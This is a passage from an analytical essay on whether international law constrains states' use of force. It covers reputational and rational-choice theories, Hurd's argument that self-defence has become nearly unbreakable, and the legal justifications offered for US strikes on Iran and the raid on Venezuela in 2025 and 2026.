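Suppose, again for illustration, that *X* is 8 and *Y* is 3. If compliance costs 2, everyone expects both states to comply, and neither improves its reputation by doing so. If it costs 5, the well-regarded state damages its reputation by breaking the rule, and the other improves its reputation by complying. If it costs 50, observers expect any state to break the rule, and nobody's reputation suffers. Guzman accepts that consequence and grants that other considerations outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade.

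The model partly favours a state that launches a preventive strike. If other governments believe that the state was about to lose millions of its people, they will expect it to attack and won't hold the attack against it. A plea of necessity is then more than a ritual, because the state can use it to show them what it stood to lose by holding back. The plea works only if they believe it, and Guzman's sketch assumes that observers already know what each state stands to gain or lose. Observers can often estimate this after an invasion, but they can hardly do so for an unfinished weapon whose danger is predicted in a classified forecast, so an attacker that wants to benefit from the plea has to produce evidence.

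Goldsmith and Posner had given several reasons to doubt that reputation matters much. One was that states may have separate reputations in separate fields, as the political scientist George Downs and Michael Jones had argued. A state with a good record on tariffs might have a poor one on pollution. Guzman answers that this separation strengthens the incentive to comply in any field where a state values its record, because good conduct elsewhere can't repair the damage. By the same reasoning, separation weakens the incentive in fields where a state expects little future cooperation. A government that depends on trade agreements but not on military allies could bomb a neighbour and lose little by it if its trading partners keep the two records apart.

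States also want other reputations, such as one for toughness, that may conflict with a reputation for keeping the law. Guzman treats these as further considerations for a state to weigh. They may matter a great deal in a crisis over a weapons programme, because a government that has threatened to strike looks weak if it then accepts a legal objection.

In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman developed the argument into a general theory of treaties and custom, based on reciprocity and retaliation as well as reputation. Retaliation is of limited help to defenders of law when it comes to the ban on force, because a state thinking of bombing its neighbour has to fear the neighbour's army whether or not the bombing is legal.

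### The method, and where interests come from

Other critics doubted that the book had tested its theory at all. In a 2006 review in the *Harvard Law Review*, Oona Hathaway and Ariel Lavinbuk distinguished the book's rationalism from its sceptical view of international law, which they called revisionism, and argued that the rationalist method did not lead to the scepticism. One difficulty is that the four patterns can be made to fit nearly any event. An analyst can attribute compliance to coinciding interests or fear of retaliation, and a breach to a change in interests. But an analyst who infers a state's interests from its behaviour can't then use them to explain that behaviour.

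The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar point against Posner's later work. In *International Law Again, Part II*, Farrell (2009) objected that its version of rational choice was too vague and general to be very informative. He accepted rational choice as an approach and had used it himself.

One of Goldsmith and Posner's case studies concerned the old rule that a neutral ship protects enemy goods on board. According to Guzman, the legal historian David Golove re-examined the disputes between Britain and the United States during the American Civil War and found that customary law had played a "surprisingly robust role" in them. Golove complained that Goldsmith and Posner had inferred motives from events and made little use of the many records in which officials explained their actions. Guzman adds a counterexample on treaties. Members of the world trading system must extend a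 concession made to one member to the others, with exceptions for free-trade areas, and he thinks the claim that this system has failed to produce cooperation among many states is plainly false.

Golove's kind of evidence exists for some uses of force, such as the quarantine of Cuba. Not all of it suggests that law mattered, but researchers can use it to study what role law played without assuming the answer.

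Paul Schiff Berman, another law professor who reviewed the book in 2006, objected to an earlier step in the argument, where Goldsmith and Posner take a state's aims as already settled. He argued that officials form their idea of the national interest partly from ideas of what is proper, and that legal norms shape those ideas, often without anyone noticing. Hardly anybody believes that a government united behind a plan will give it up just because a treaty forbids it, so in Berman's view the book refuted a position that few people held. Law has its effect earlier, while officials are forming their aims, much as most people at home refrain from theft without first checking whether police are nearby.

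Berman also denied that a state has a single interest. A state consists of officials with different loyalties, and any of them can use a legal rule against the others. In 1962, for example, officials who preferred a blockade of Cuba to an air strike could say that the law favoured a blockade. Opponents of a war outside government can use legal objections in the same way, and surveys can test whether this changes support for a strike.

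Goldsmith and Posner can accept a good deal of this, because their theory takes interests as given. But if legal norms help shape what a government wants, the finding that governments pursue what they want no longer shows that law has no effect. Berman's argument has a related weakness, because an influence that officials don't notice is hard to distinguish from no influence. Supporting his argument would require cases in which the legal norm conflicted with other considerations.

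### The answer of 2021

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) judged that their book "has aged well". They said the scholarship it had attacked oddly combined a belief that international law was powerful, growing and liberal with close reading of treaties, judgments and official statements to try to show what the law required. Yet many of those texts recorded narrow bargains between self-interested states, and others expressed hopes that most states clearly did not regard as binding. The Charter, with its veto and its ban on force, has elements of both.

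More broadly, Posner and Goldsmith claimed that sceptical, social-scientific methods had become a normal way to study international law, and that the idealistic view was in shambles, unable to explain the turmoil in world politics.

The spread of the rational-choice method vindicates only the method, since Guzman used it too and reached the opposite conclusion about whether law can matter. The turmoil is good evidence against the expectation that law would restrain power politics. It is weaker evidence for the claim that law has no effect, for the reason Henkin gave Franck in 1971. To support that claim, Posner and Goldsmith would need to show that states would have behaved the same way without the rule, which disorder alone cannot show.

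### Which parts survive for the use of force

The sceptics' argument should be strongest for the use of force. The possible gain from a strike can be enormous, and the condition for cooperation is harder to meet as *g* rises. Repetition also gives states less reason to cooperate over force than over trade. Trading partners deal with each other every day, but two states may face a decision about bombing a laboratory once in a generation, and a strike may be meant to ensure that the problem never returns.

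Suppose that a state would lose 5 in cooperation by breaking the law. If its government thinks a strike is worth 100 more than doing nothing, it will strike anyway. But governments rarely choose only between a strike and nothing. If an air strike seems worth 3 more than a blockade, and only the air strike is plainly illegal, the loss of 5 is enough to make the government choose the blockade. The American choice to blockade Cuba in 1962 may have been such a case. Goldsmith and Posner's absolute claim is wrong in such cases, but they are consistent with a weaker claim, that governments seldom let legal argument override what they see as a vital interest.

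The rational-choice account of legal talk is partly right. It fits the short letters of unproven claims that states send to the Security Council, which any attacker can easily write, but it fits poorly when a state reveals evidence, accepts inspectors or limits its own later freedom of action.

An attacker that has few repeated dealings with its target must still deal with other states, and it may need bases, overflight rights, intelligence or votes from those that are watching. Accounts of reputation usually measure the attacker's loss by its exclusion from future treaties, which a government that fears for its survival may not care much about. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, proposes that a violation can also harm the violator's security. The violation can act as a focal point, a conspicuous sign that leads states to the same conclusion without consulting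 each other, and they may conclude that the violator threatens them too.

This is coordination, one of Goldsmith and Posner's own four patterns, so they have no principled reason to exclude it. But it reopens the question of indeterminacy, which they had been able to ignore, because states can converge on a sign only if most of them read it the same way. Most states read Iraq's annexation of Kuwait the same way, but lawyers in allied capitals disagreed about the quarantine of Cuba. An attacker whose case is merely arguable may therefore avoid much of the consequences, even if its argument is the weaker one.

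States that agree on what the law says may still not act together when it is broken. Each state that condemns an attack would still prefer that others punish the attacker. This problem made Goldsmith and Posner doubt cooperation among many states. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid but imposed no sanctions. The United States held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel, then released them about two months later.

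## Hurd's argument that the ban on war permits war, 2002 to 2017

In 1981 the United States told the Security Council that the mere capacity to injure another state did not justify defensive force. By 2002 President George W. Bush's administration wanted a wider right to strike first, and it made the case in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* (2002), a chapter of that year's National Security Strategy. The administration acknowledged that lawyers had often required an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilisation of forces, before a state could strike first. It argued that the concept of imminence had to change because terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. In its view, the worse the possible attack, the stronger the case for acting early, even if nobody knew when or where it would come.

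The administration called this pre-emption, which usually means anticipatory self-defence. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, pointed out that the strategy also covered preventive war, because it allowed force against a danger that was still growing. The administration warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but it gave no test for distinguishing the two beyond promising that its own reasons would be clear and its force measured.

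In early 2004, after the United States had invaded Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell narrowed the doctrine. According to *Ethical and Legal Dimensions of Preemption* (2004), he wrote that it applied only to threats from terrorists and other non-state groups that nobody could deter, and that the administration meant part of the doctrine's tone to alarm adversaries.

### Force against armed groups

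The wider right of self-defence gained more acceptance when it was invoked against armed groups. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence, although the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, which was not a state. The United States later used drones to kill suspected members of al-Qaeda and allied groups in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. Attorney General Eric Holder set out the official defence of this policy in 2012. Hurd summarises it as the claim that self-defence permits the United States to kill members of these groups anywhere in the world if it cannot capture them.

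A strike of this kind hits the territory of a state that may not have attacked anyone. The United States argues that the victim of an attack may use force there if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The doctrine treats force on the host's territory as necessary because the host has failed to stop the group, not because the host is an attacker.

The main test came in Syria. In *How the War Against ISIS Changed International Law*, Scharf (2016) recounts how the United States and its partners began bombing the Islamic State group (ISIS) in August 2014. Iraq had consented to strikes on its territory, but Syria had not, and Russia prevented the Security Council from authorising them. The United States tried arguments based on humanitarian intervention, failed states and hot pursuit before it settled on self-defence. Canada, Turkey and Australia sent the Council letters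 in 2015 that also relied on Syria's inability or unwillingness to act, and Syria protested.

### Hurd's argument

Hurd explained this widening of self-defence in the 2016 article on the ban on war and in a 2017 book, *How to Do Things with International Law*. Under the Charter, defence is the only lawful reason for a government to go to war without the Security Council. Hurd accepts that this was a real change, since no government now says that it is fighting for profit, colonies or honour. But in Hurd's view, a government with a security reason now has a justification that its predecessors lacked, one that nearly every state has endorsed in advance.

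Somebody must then decide what counts as self-defence. In Hurd's account, lawyers draw on what states have done and claimed in earlier cases, and on what the state now using force needs for its security. Both sources are reasonable, because a treaty rests on how its parties have understood the promises they consented to, and judging whether force was necessary requires asking what the danger was.

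Hurd argues that these sources have moved the rule far from its text. When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, the American delegate Harold Stassen said his delegation had meant to exclude self-defence before an armed attack. Yet states and lawyers accepted anticipatory self-defence almost from the start. The limit on how long after an attack a state could respond also loosened. The United States called its bombing of Libya in April 1986 self-defence, although it came some ten days after the Berlin discotheque attack that prompted it. States also kept fighting in self-defence after the Council had acted on Kuwait in 1990 and Afghanistan in 2001, despite the limit in Article 51, and the Council endorsed this.

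The meaning of "self" in self-defence also expanded. Supporters of Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, where hijackers were holding Israeli hostages, treated protecting citizens abroad as self-defence. NATO, an alliance formed to defend its members' territory, came to define security by function rather than geography, and fought in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya. Hurd concludes that governments now treat a threat to their interests as enough to justify force, although the Charter requires an armed attack.

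Powerful states use force abroad more than others do, and lawyers give their views more weight when interpreting practice. The rule therefore shifts toward what those states want, and many lawyers welcome this. Franck, who had pronounced the ban dead in 1970, later wrote that a strictly literal reading of the Charter's security system had become unworkable.

Hurd calls the ban "law that cannot be broken" because, he argues, a state that fights for its security automatically complies with the Charter. He suggests that Machiavelli, who held that a necessary war is just, could today call such a war legal.

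### Law as a source of power

Koskenniemi traced the law's indeterminacy to a contradiction between two ways of justifying law, which state practice could not remove. In Hurd's account, which doesn't depend on that contradiction, a rule may be fairly clear at a given moment, and may even count against a powerful state, but it changes as governments use it. The parity claim compares two opposing arguments at a single moment, while Hurd's theory follows one argument over time. His theory implies that an argument most lawyers reject today may become good law if powerful states repeat it and others go along with it.

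This movement is possible even where a ban has no exceptions. The book's chapter on torture, as CESRAN's *Book Review* describes it, shows how governments can defend very different policies under the same rules. American officials after 2001 argued that their interrogation methods were not torture, rather than claiming a right to torture prisoners.

Hurd also rejects Goldsmith and Posner's view that legal argument has no influence of its own. In *The international rule of law and the domestic analogy* (2015), Hurd reasons that if having a legal justification adds to a state's power, then lacking one must limit it. A government with a plausible legal case may find it easier to win over allies, legislators and voters. The arguments over Syria fit this view fairly well. Any of the first three would have served if the American government had only wanted to offer some legal argument, yet it went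 on to a fourth. It apparently cared how others would receive its case, although this does not prove that it gained anything by changing its argument.

Anne Peters, a German international lawyer, doubts that Hurd's theory differs much from realism, the school that explains world politics by power. In *How Not to Do Things with International Law*, Peters (2018) argues that Hurd may unintentionally support the realist view that law is power politics in disguise. If strong states shape the rules to fit their interests, it is hard to see what the rules add. Rajeesh Kumar, reviewing the book for CESRAN, makes a similar objection and notes that two of its three case studies concern the United States, whose experience may not be typical.

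Hurd can reply that power and legitimacy help a state in different ways, and that a strong state without a legal case will find the same war harder to wage. How much harder depends on whose help it needs, and a country that can launch missiles from its own ships may need very little.

Peters also objects that Hurd describes rule *by* law, in which rulers use law as a tool, rather than the rule *of* law, in which law binds them too. Hurd's 2015 article contains an answer, which is that the domestic ideal developed to control a central government, and states have no such government above them. Hurd therefore uses "international rule of law" to mean the expectation that states will explain their conduct in legal terms. This defends his use of the phrase but leaves open whether a government can fail to meet that expectation.

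### What a state needs and what it thinks it needs

Hurd's last step depends on an ambiguity about whether need is judged by the state's own understanding or by the facts. In one sentence of the 2016 article, a state complies automatically when it pursues its security interests as it understands them. Two sentences later, a critic can defeat a plea of self-defence by showing that the war was not in fact necessary.

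- On the belief test, a war is lawful if the government sincerely thinks its security requires it. Only a government that lies about its motives can break the law.
- On the fact test, a war is lawful only if security does require it. A frightened government can break the law without knowing it.

A government that sincerely believes it is in danger can hardly break the ban under the belief test, though it can under the fact test if it misjudges the danger, as governments often do. Hurd's evidence about practice shows that lawyers consider more kinds of danger than they did in 1945, but it does not show that they have stopped asking whether the danger was real.

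The belief test is also hard to reconcile with Hurd's claim that legal justification adds to a state's power. A plea can persuade an audience only if it could have failed. If every war that a government thought necessary were lawful, other states would learn from a plea of self-defence only that the government wanted to fight, which is as little as they learn in Posner and Goldsmith's pooling model.

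Hurd's best answer is that unbreakable law describes how disputes end. Except in the few cases that reach a court, nobody has the authority to reject a plea of self-defence for good, so each side keeps its own view of the danger and of the law. Hurd expects the argument over American bombing of ISIS in Syria to go on without a settled answer. The plea can still carry some information, because the Charter excludes other motives and a government that claims self-defence has to present its war as a response to danger. Hurd also says that a state cannot make whatever it likes lawful merely by claiming that it is. On this reading, a state can break the ban but may never have to admit it, which is a more modest conclusion than Hurd's phrase suggests and easier to defend.

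### Iraq in 2003

Hurd grants that the ban still makes it harder for governments to act without a good legal argument, and to fight for aims other than defence, including humanitarian ones. Hurd also notes that critics widely condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal because Iraq did not appear to have committed an armed attack.

Iraq should have been an easy case for the theory. The United States, the world's strongest state, had a security reason for the war and had published a doctrine covering such cases six months earlier. Many critics disputed the danger, but the legal objection that Hurd reports was that there had been no attack. That objection matters only if governments and lawyers still treated an armed attack as the trigger for self-defence.

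The invading governments seem to have expected that objection. They based their formal legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions about Iraq rather than on the doctrine of pre-emption. Britain's Attorney General had advised his government in March 2003 that international law recognised no right to use force against a future danger.

Eighteen months after the United States invaded Iraq, Hendrickson and Tucker (2004) judged in *The Sources of American Legitimacy* that the war had left American credibility "in tatters". They blamed both the lack of a legal basis and the lack of support from traditional allies, so their account cannot separate the effect of law from that of diplomacy. The two may not be fully separable, since some allies gave legal reasons for staying out.

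Hurd can easily explain this criticism. A war's opponents can appeal to the law just as its supporters can, and both sides fought over the war's legality because legality affects legitimacy. But the opponents' charge was damaging only because many people believed that the United States had broken the rule. Hurd's theory of legitimacy therefore explains Iraq better than the idea that the law cannot be broken.

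### The oil platforms

The International Court of Justice considered something close to the belief test in the same year. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, both countries attacked ships in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and in April 1988 an American frigate struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran for both. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018) write in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* that American warships responded on 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988 by destroying offshore oil installations that Iran's national oil company ran for commercial purposes.

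Iran sued under its 1955 commercial treaty with the United States. Like the treaty in the *Nicaragua* case, it allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and the United States asked the International Court of Justice for some discretion in deciding what those measures were. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court read the treaty in light of the general law on force and held that the necessity requirement was strict and objective, with no room for discretion. The United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. It had also described one of the platforms as a target of opportunity, which made it hard to argue that destroying that platform was necessary.

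Iran still won no compensation. Its claim depended on the treaty's protection of commerce between the two countries, and the Court found that the attacks had not interfered with any such commerce. The first platforms were under repair when the Americans struck them, and by the second operation an American embargo had ended the oil trade.

Hurd could use much of this as evidence for the permissive view. The ruling came more than fifteen years after the attacks, depended on an old commercial treaty and imposed no penalty. Some of the judges doubted that the Court should have ruled on self-defence at all. In his *Separate Opinion*, Kooijmans (2003) argued that the only issue was whether the United States had violated the commerce clause, and he called part of the Court's formal decision *obiter dictum*, a remark that the result did not require. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment,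 concludes that the Court should have dealt with the case differently and that it treated the law of self-defence inadequately.

Rosalyn Higgins (2003) raised a more practical problem in her *Separate Opinion*, where she criticised the Court for failing to say what standard of proof it was applying. Even an objective requirement can leave a government a good deal of freedom if nobody knows how much evidence satisfies it. A state planning an attack cannot tell from the judgment whether its intelligence must show that the danger is probable or nearly certain.

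Delay and the lack of a penalty show that the law on force is weakly enforced, not that the United States had complied with it. As in the *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court treated necessity as something a government can be wrong about, which is hard to reconcile with the belief test.

### When other states go along

The theory also has to explain how practice changes a rule. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a new exception needs the agreement of other states, and since 1945 those states have responded very differently to different claims.

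| Claim | Response of other governments | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A state may strike first when an attack is imminent | Many accept it, though some still read Article 51 literally | Wider than the Charter's text |
| A state may defend itself against an armed group | The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 2001 | Wider, to a disputed extent |
| It may do so in a host state that is unwilling or unable to act | Several American allies agree, Syria protested, and many governments have taken no clear position | Unsettled |
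| A state may use force before an attack is imminent | Few have endorsed it | Little or no change |

The clearest refusal concerned the last claim. After the invasion of Iraq, the UN Secretary-General asked a panel of senior officials and diplomats to review the rules on collective security. The panel accepted force against an imminent attack but, in a sentence von Carlowitz quotes, did not favour "the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". It recommended that states with a good case for preventive action bring that case to the Security Council. *Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, a 2018 article in the American Journal of International Law, likewise finds that governments have not widely endorsed the broadest claims of anticipatory self-defence. It adds that even those claims would not allow a state to annex foreign territory.

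Hurd's strongest reply is that lawyers may later count a state's silence as acceptance, an inference that Koskenniemi also distrusted. Most governments say nothing about most uses of force, and a small state that depends on a powerful one for aid or weapons has good reason to keep quiet. A powerful state can repeat its claim for decades, and its opponents must object each time. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine may well become established this way without most states ever agreeing to it.

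The preventive claim probably failed because it threatens more governments. Silence does not explain the failure, since the same powerful state made both claims, and it made the preventive one with more publicity and to much the same audience. Few governments expect to be treated like al-Qaeda or ISIS, but many can imagine a stronger neighbour describing their own weapons or laboratories as a gathering danger. That gives them a reason to object that has little to do with devotion to the Charter.

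Russia met this kind of resistance in 2022. It invoked Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin described NATO's expansion as a threat to Russia's existence. Within a week, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion as aggression. The vote did not stop the war, but Russia, even as a permanent member of the Security Council, could not persuade most other governments to accept its fear of a future danger as grounds for self-defence.

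## Legal arguments offered and withheld for strikes on Iran and Venezuela, 2025 to 2026

Russia gave the Security Council a legal argument for invading Ukraine, and most governments rejected it. In the ten months from June 2025, the United States was less consistent about offering legal arguments for its own uses of force. After bombing nuclear sites in Iran, it sent the Council a conventional letter claiming self-defence, but it sent no letter when it seized the president of Venezuela. It then went to war with Iran and changed its legal explanation several times in eight weeks.

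The same US administration made the decisions on Iran and Venezuela, so they are easier to compare than decisions made decades apart. The two attacks on Iran mainly test the parity claim, because the United States offered legal arguments for both and lawyers could judge them. Venezuela tests the assumption that a government will always use a legal argument if it has one. Britain's decisions on whether to let the United States use its bases are the best evidence on the no-effect claim.

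### The strikes of June 2025

Iran has belonged since 1970 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from building nuclear weapons. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) reports that in early 2025 American intelligence believed Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon. It also believed Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days but needed at least a year to fit a warhead to a ballistic missile. The United States and Iran began talks in April, with Oman as mediator. On 12 June the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American bombers and submarines struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

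In a letter to the Council on 17 June, Israel argued that Iranian attacks were imminent, that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, and that it had acted in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Israel had defended the Osirak raid in much the same way, but its case against Iran was stronger in one respect, because Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024.

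The United States argued that it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. In its letter of 27 June, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, it called Israel's attack the latest stage of an international armed conflict. It described its own strikes as necessary, proportionate and aimed only at the nuclear programme, and said that peaceful measures "were exhausted". Galbraith points out that this argument depended on Israel's, since the United States had no right to help with an attack that Israel had no right to make.

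When the Council met on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. The representatives of Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were lawful. Britain said it had not taken part and the United States had acted to relieve a serious threat, but did not say whether the strikes were legal. Iran later called the American justification a false pretence, in a letter that the United Nations (2025) also published. The Council had condemned the attack on Osirak. It passed no resolution condemning the American strikes, but the United States could have vetoed one.

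The American letter contained a recognisable legal argument, and a few respected lawyers saw some merit in the Israeli case behind it. Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, was open to treating Israel's June attack as anticipatory self-defence. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen did not think an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, but thought Israel was still responding to an armed attack by Iran and the groups it backed. Most international lawyers disagreed with all three. Galbraith adds that the months since Iran's last direct strike and the size of Israel's operation raised serious questions about necessity and proportionality. The critics had the better argument, but this was the closest any of the American operations came to being a hard legal case.

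### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. American officials put the death toll at about 75, and Venezuelan officials put it at 100. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the strikes had protected the people carrying out an arrest warrant. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the action was a "law enforcement operation" and not a war.

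According to Alexianu, the United States made no argument under the Charter in its official statement to the Council and sent no Article 51 report. Waltz mentioned Article 51 briefly in a television interview, apparently only once.

Calling the raid law enforcement does not answer the legal objection, because a state may not make arrests on another state's territory without that state's consent, even though it may pass laws about some crimes committed abroad. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* notes that after Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the Security Council, with American support, asked Israel to make reparation. In 1989 the State Department's Legal Adviser, Abraham Sofaer, told Congress that arrests without consent had no justification in international law apart from self-defence.

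The United States had other arguments available. In October 2025 it had told the Council that the actions of drug cartels amounted to an armed attack, and used that theory to defend 35 strikes on boats, which killed at least 115 people. When it invaded Panama in 1989 to capture General Manuel Noriega, it cited the approval of the country's elected government and attacks on American servicemen. It also regarded Maduro's presidency as illegitimate, so it could have sought an invitation to intervene from his opponents.

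Self-defence against drug cartels and consent from outside Maduro's government would both have been poor arguments. No court or body of states has treated drug trafficking as an armed attack. Only Maduro's officials could consent, because they controlled the country, and the UN General Assembly had condemned the invasion of Panama despite the claim of approval. But both were recognisable legal arguments, and the United States had been making the cartel argument for months. Its silence therefore doesn't refute the claim that a legal argument is available for almost any use of force, though it does show that a government may not bother to use an argument it has.

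The number of governments counted as critical of the raid on Venezuela depends on whether silent members of a bloc are included. Alexianu cites a compilation with critical responses from 119 states, mixed or neutral ones from 46 and supportive ones from 25. Heinz (2026), in *Tracking Global Responses to US Aggression in Venezuela*, gave almost the same totals on 14 January: 117, 46 and 25. The tracker, kept for a Quaker peace organisation that opposed the raid, counted members of two UN groupings as critical by default, because those groupings had criticised the United States on their behalf. Only 37 of the 117 were included because of their own statements, and Heinz classed 30 of those as vocal. Without the silent members, critics still outnumber supporters, by 37 to 25.

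American allies were mostly cautious. Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Offer Muted Response After Trump's Venezuela Raid* (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Thailand avoided condemning the raid. French President Emmanuel Macron had endorsed Maduro's capture, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a French envoy telling the Council that the operation ran counter to the principle of non-use of force.

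None of the 25 supporters defended the raid as lawful. The Greek prime minister welcomed the end of Maduro's rule and said it was not the time to comment on legality. Alexianu explains that the United States had offered no legal interpretation for its friends to endorse. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence than an express admission that the raid was illegal. Still, any of them could have made its own argument, as governments often do for an ally. It is hard to find two equally good legal cases here, because nobody presented the case that the raid was lawful.

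### The war on Iran and its first explanations

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States called its operation Epic Fury and said it would destroy Iran's missiles, missile industry and navy and ensure that Iran never got nuclear weapons. At the time, the United States was again negotiating with Iran through Oman, and Omani mediators had said technical talks would continue the following week.

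Israel's defence minister called the operation a "preemptive attack", and Israel described the killing of Khamenei as part of an ongoing armed conflict. American officials gave several explanations in the first days, and Shany and Cohen collected some of them in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026).

| When | Who | Explanation | What it needed to succeed |
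|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Waltz, at the Security Council | Iran had committed a series of armed attacks over 47 years | An attack that was still going on |
| First days of the war | President Trump | Iran was going to attack first | Evidence that Iran had planned an attack |
| First days of the war | Rubio, who later retreated from it | If Israel attacked alone, Iran would hit American forces | A lawful Israeli attack, because no state may claim self-defence against lawful self-defence |
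| 10 March | Waltz, in a letter to the Council | Decades of Iranian conduct bear on whether the threat was imminent | A reason to expect an attack soon |
| 21 April | The State Department's Legal Adviser | An armed conflict was already under way | A rule that a state in a conflict need not justify attacking again |

Waltz made his formal case in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He claimed both American self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel, and wrote that any analysis of imminence "must account for" decades of Iranian conduct. His examples ranged from the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 to the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. He added that Iran had greatly expanded its missile production since June 2025 to protect the rebuilding of its nuclear programme, and that it had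 refused to negotiate in good faith.

A government's record is reasonable evidence of what it intends, but much weaker evidence of when it will act. If Iran's conduct since 1979 made an attack imminent in February 2026, most of the same conduct made one imminent in 2006 and 2016. The record might raise the probability that Iran will attack at some point without changing the probability that it will attack this month, and imminence depends on the latter. An imminence requirement that a state can meet continuously for decades no longer separates anticipatory force from preventive force.

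Brian Finucane, a lawyer who once helped draft such letters for the US government, answered Waltz in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). He noted that the United States had fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988 without claiming that the events of 1979 gave it the right. Officials with access to the intelligence also contradicted the letter. Shortly before the war, Rubio had said that Iran was not enriching uranium, and on 17 March the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat".

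### The argument from an ongoing conflict

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published a much longer defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on 21 April, nearly eight weeks into the war. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) noted that the department sends most of its statements to the media but only posted this one on its website. The defence's argument has six steps.

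1. Iran attacked Israel directly in 2024, and for years Iran and its proxies attacked Americans.
2. These attacks began armed conflicts in which Israel and the United States were defending themselves.
3. A conflict ends only when military operations have closed with some stability. The ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for talks, and all sides went on planning to fight.
4. The conflict was therefore still under way on 28 February 2026.
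5. A state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that its force is necessary and proportionate.
6. Even if it must, the scale of the Iranian threat satisfies necessity and proportionality.

Rubinstein said that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". The government had dropped the argument that Waltz's letter emphasised six weeks earlier.

Finucane replied in Just Security that Rubinstein had identified no armed attack that would justify the war. Iran's barrages against Israel in April and October 2024 both followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials in a government building in Damascus. Rubinstein did not explain how the Hamas attack of October 2023 legally counted as an attack by Iran. Apart from the embassy seizure, he did not show in detail which attacks on Americans were legally attributable to Iran. He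 named no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the June ceasefire and the new war.

The third step conflicts with what the Trump administration had said. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended.

Finucane's most important objection is that the fifth step confuses *jus in bello*, the rules on how to fight, with *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may use force. "Armed conflict" is a term from the first set of rules. Lawyers set its threshold very low so that prisoners and civilians are protected as soon as fighting starts, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough. The threshold for an "armed attack" is much higher, because meeting it permits a war. Rubinstein showed that there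 was an armed conflict, then claimed a permission that only an armed attack gives. An armed conflict also does not establish which side is defending itself, because the aggressor is in the conflict too. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

Rubinstein's main authority for the fifth step was a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan. Egan said that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each new action against the group. He did not say that necessity and proportionality lapse, and a US government framework from the same year stated that both still apply when force could affect the rights of other states. Rubinstein also extended Egan's point from armed groups to a state. Rubinstein's list of factors for judging imminence cites an article by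 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem that also concerns non-state actors.

This borrowing supports part of Hurd's theory that governments widen the rule by using it, since American lawyers applied to a government the reasoning they had developed for al-Qaeda and ISIS. Other states have less reason to tolerate that reasoning when it is applied to a government, because it could then be used against them.

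The history of negotiations weakens the sixth step, in which Rubinstein argued that the war was necessary anyway. Finucane pointed out that Israel's attack had cut short the 2025 talks and that the 2026 talks had not reached a dead end. In 2018, the United States had also left an earlier agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Even if the talks had failed, the required armed attack would still have been missing.

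Rubinstein's argument also created a problem under American law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president sixty days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. If the fighting of 2026 was part of a conflict under way since at least June 2025, as Rubinstein maintained, the sixty days had run out long before that fighting began.

A footnote to the statement comes closer to a theory of preventive self-defence. In it, Rubinstein wrote that the last effective chance to defend a population against a "rogue regime" would come before the regime obtained a nuclear weapon. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Osirak in 1981, and the United States rejected it that year. Rubinstein did not base the legal case for the war on the footnote, so it is weak evidence that the United States has adopted the theory, but later governments can quote it.

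### A better case for the war

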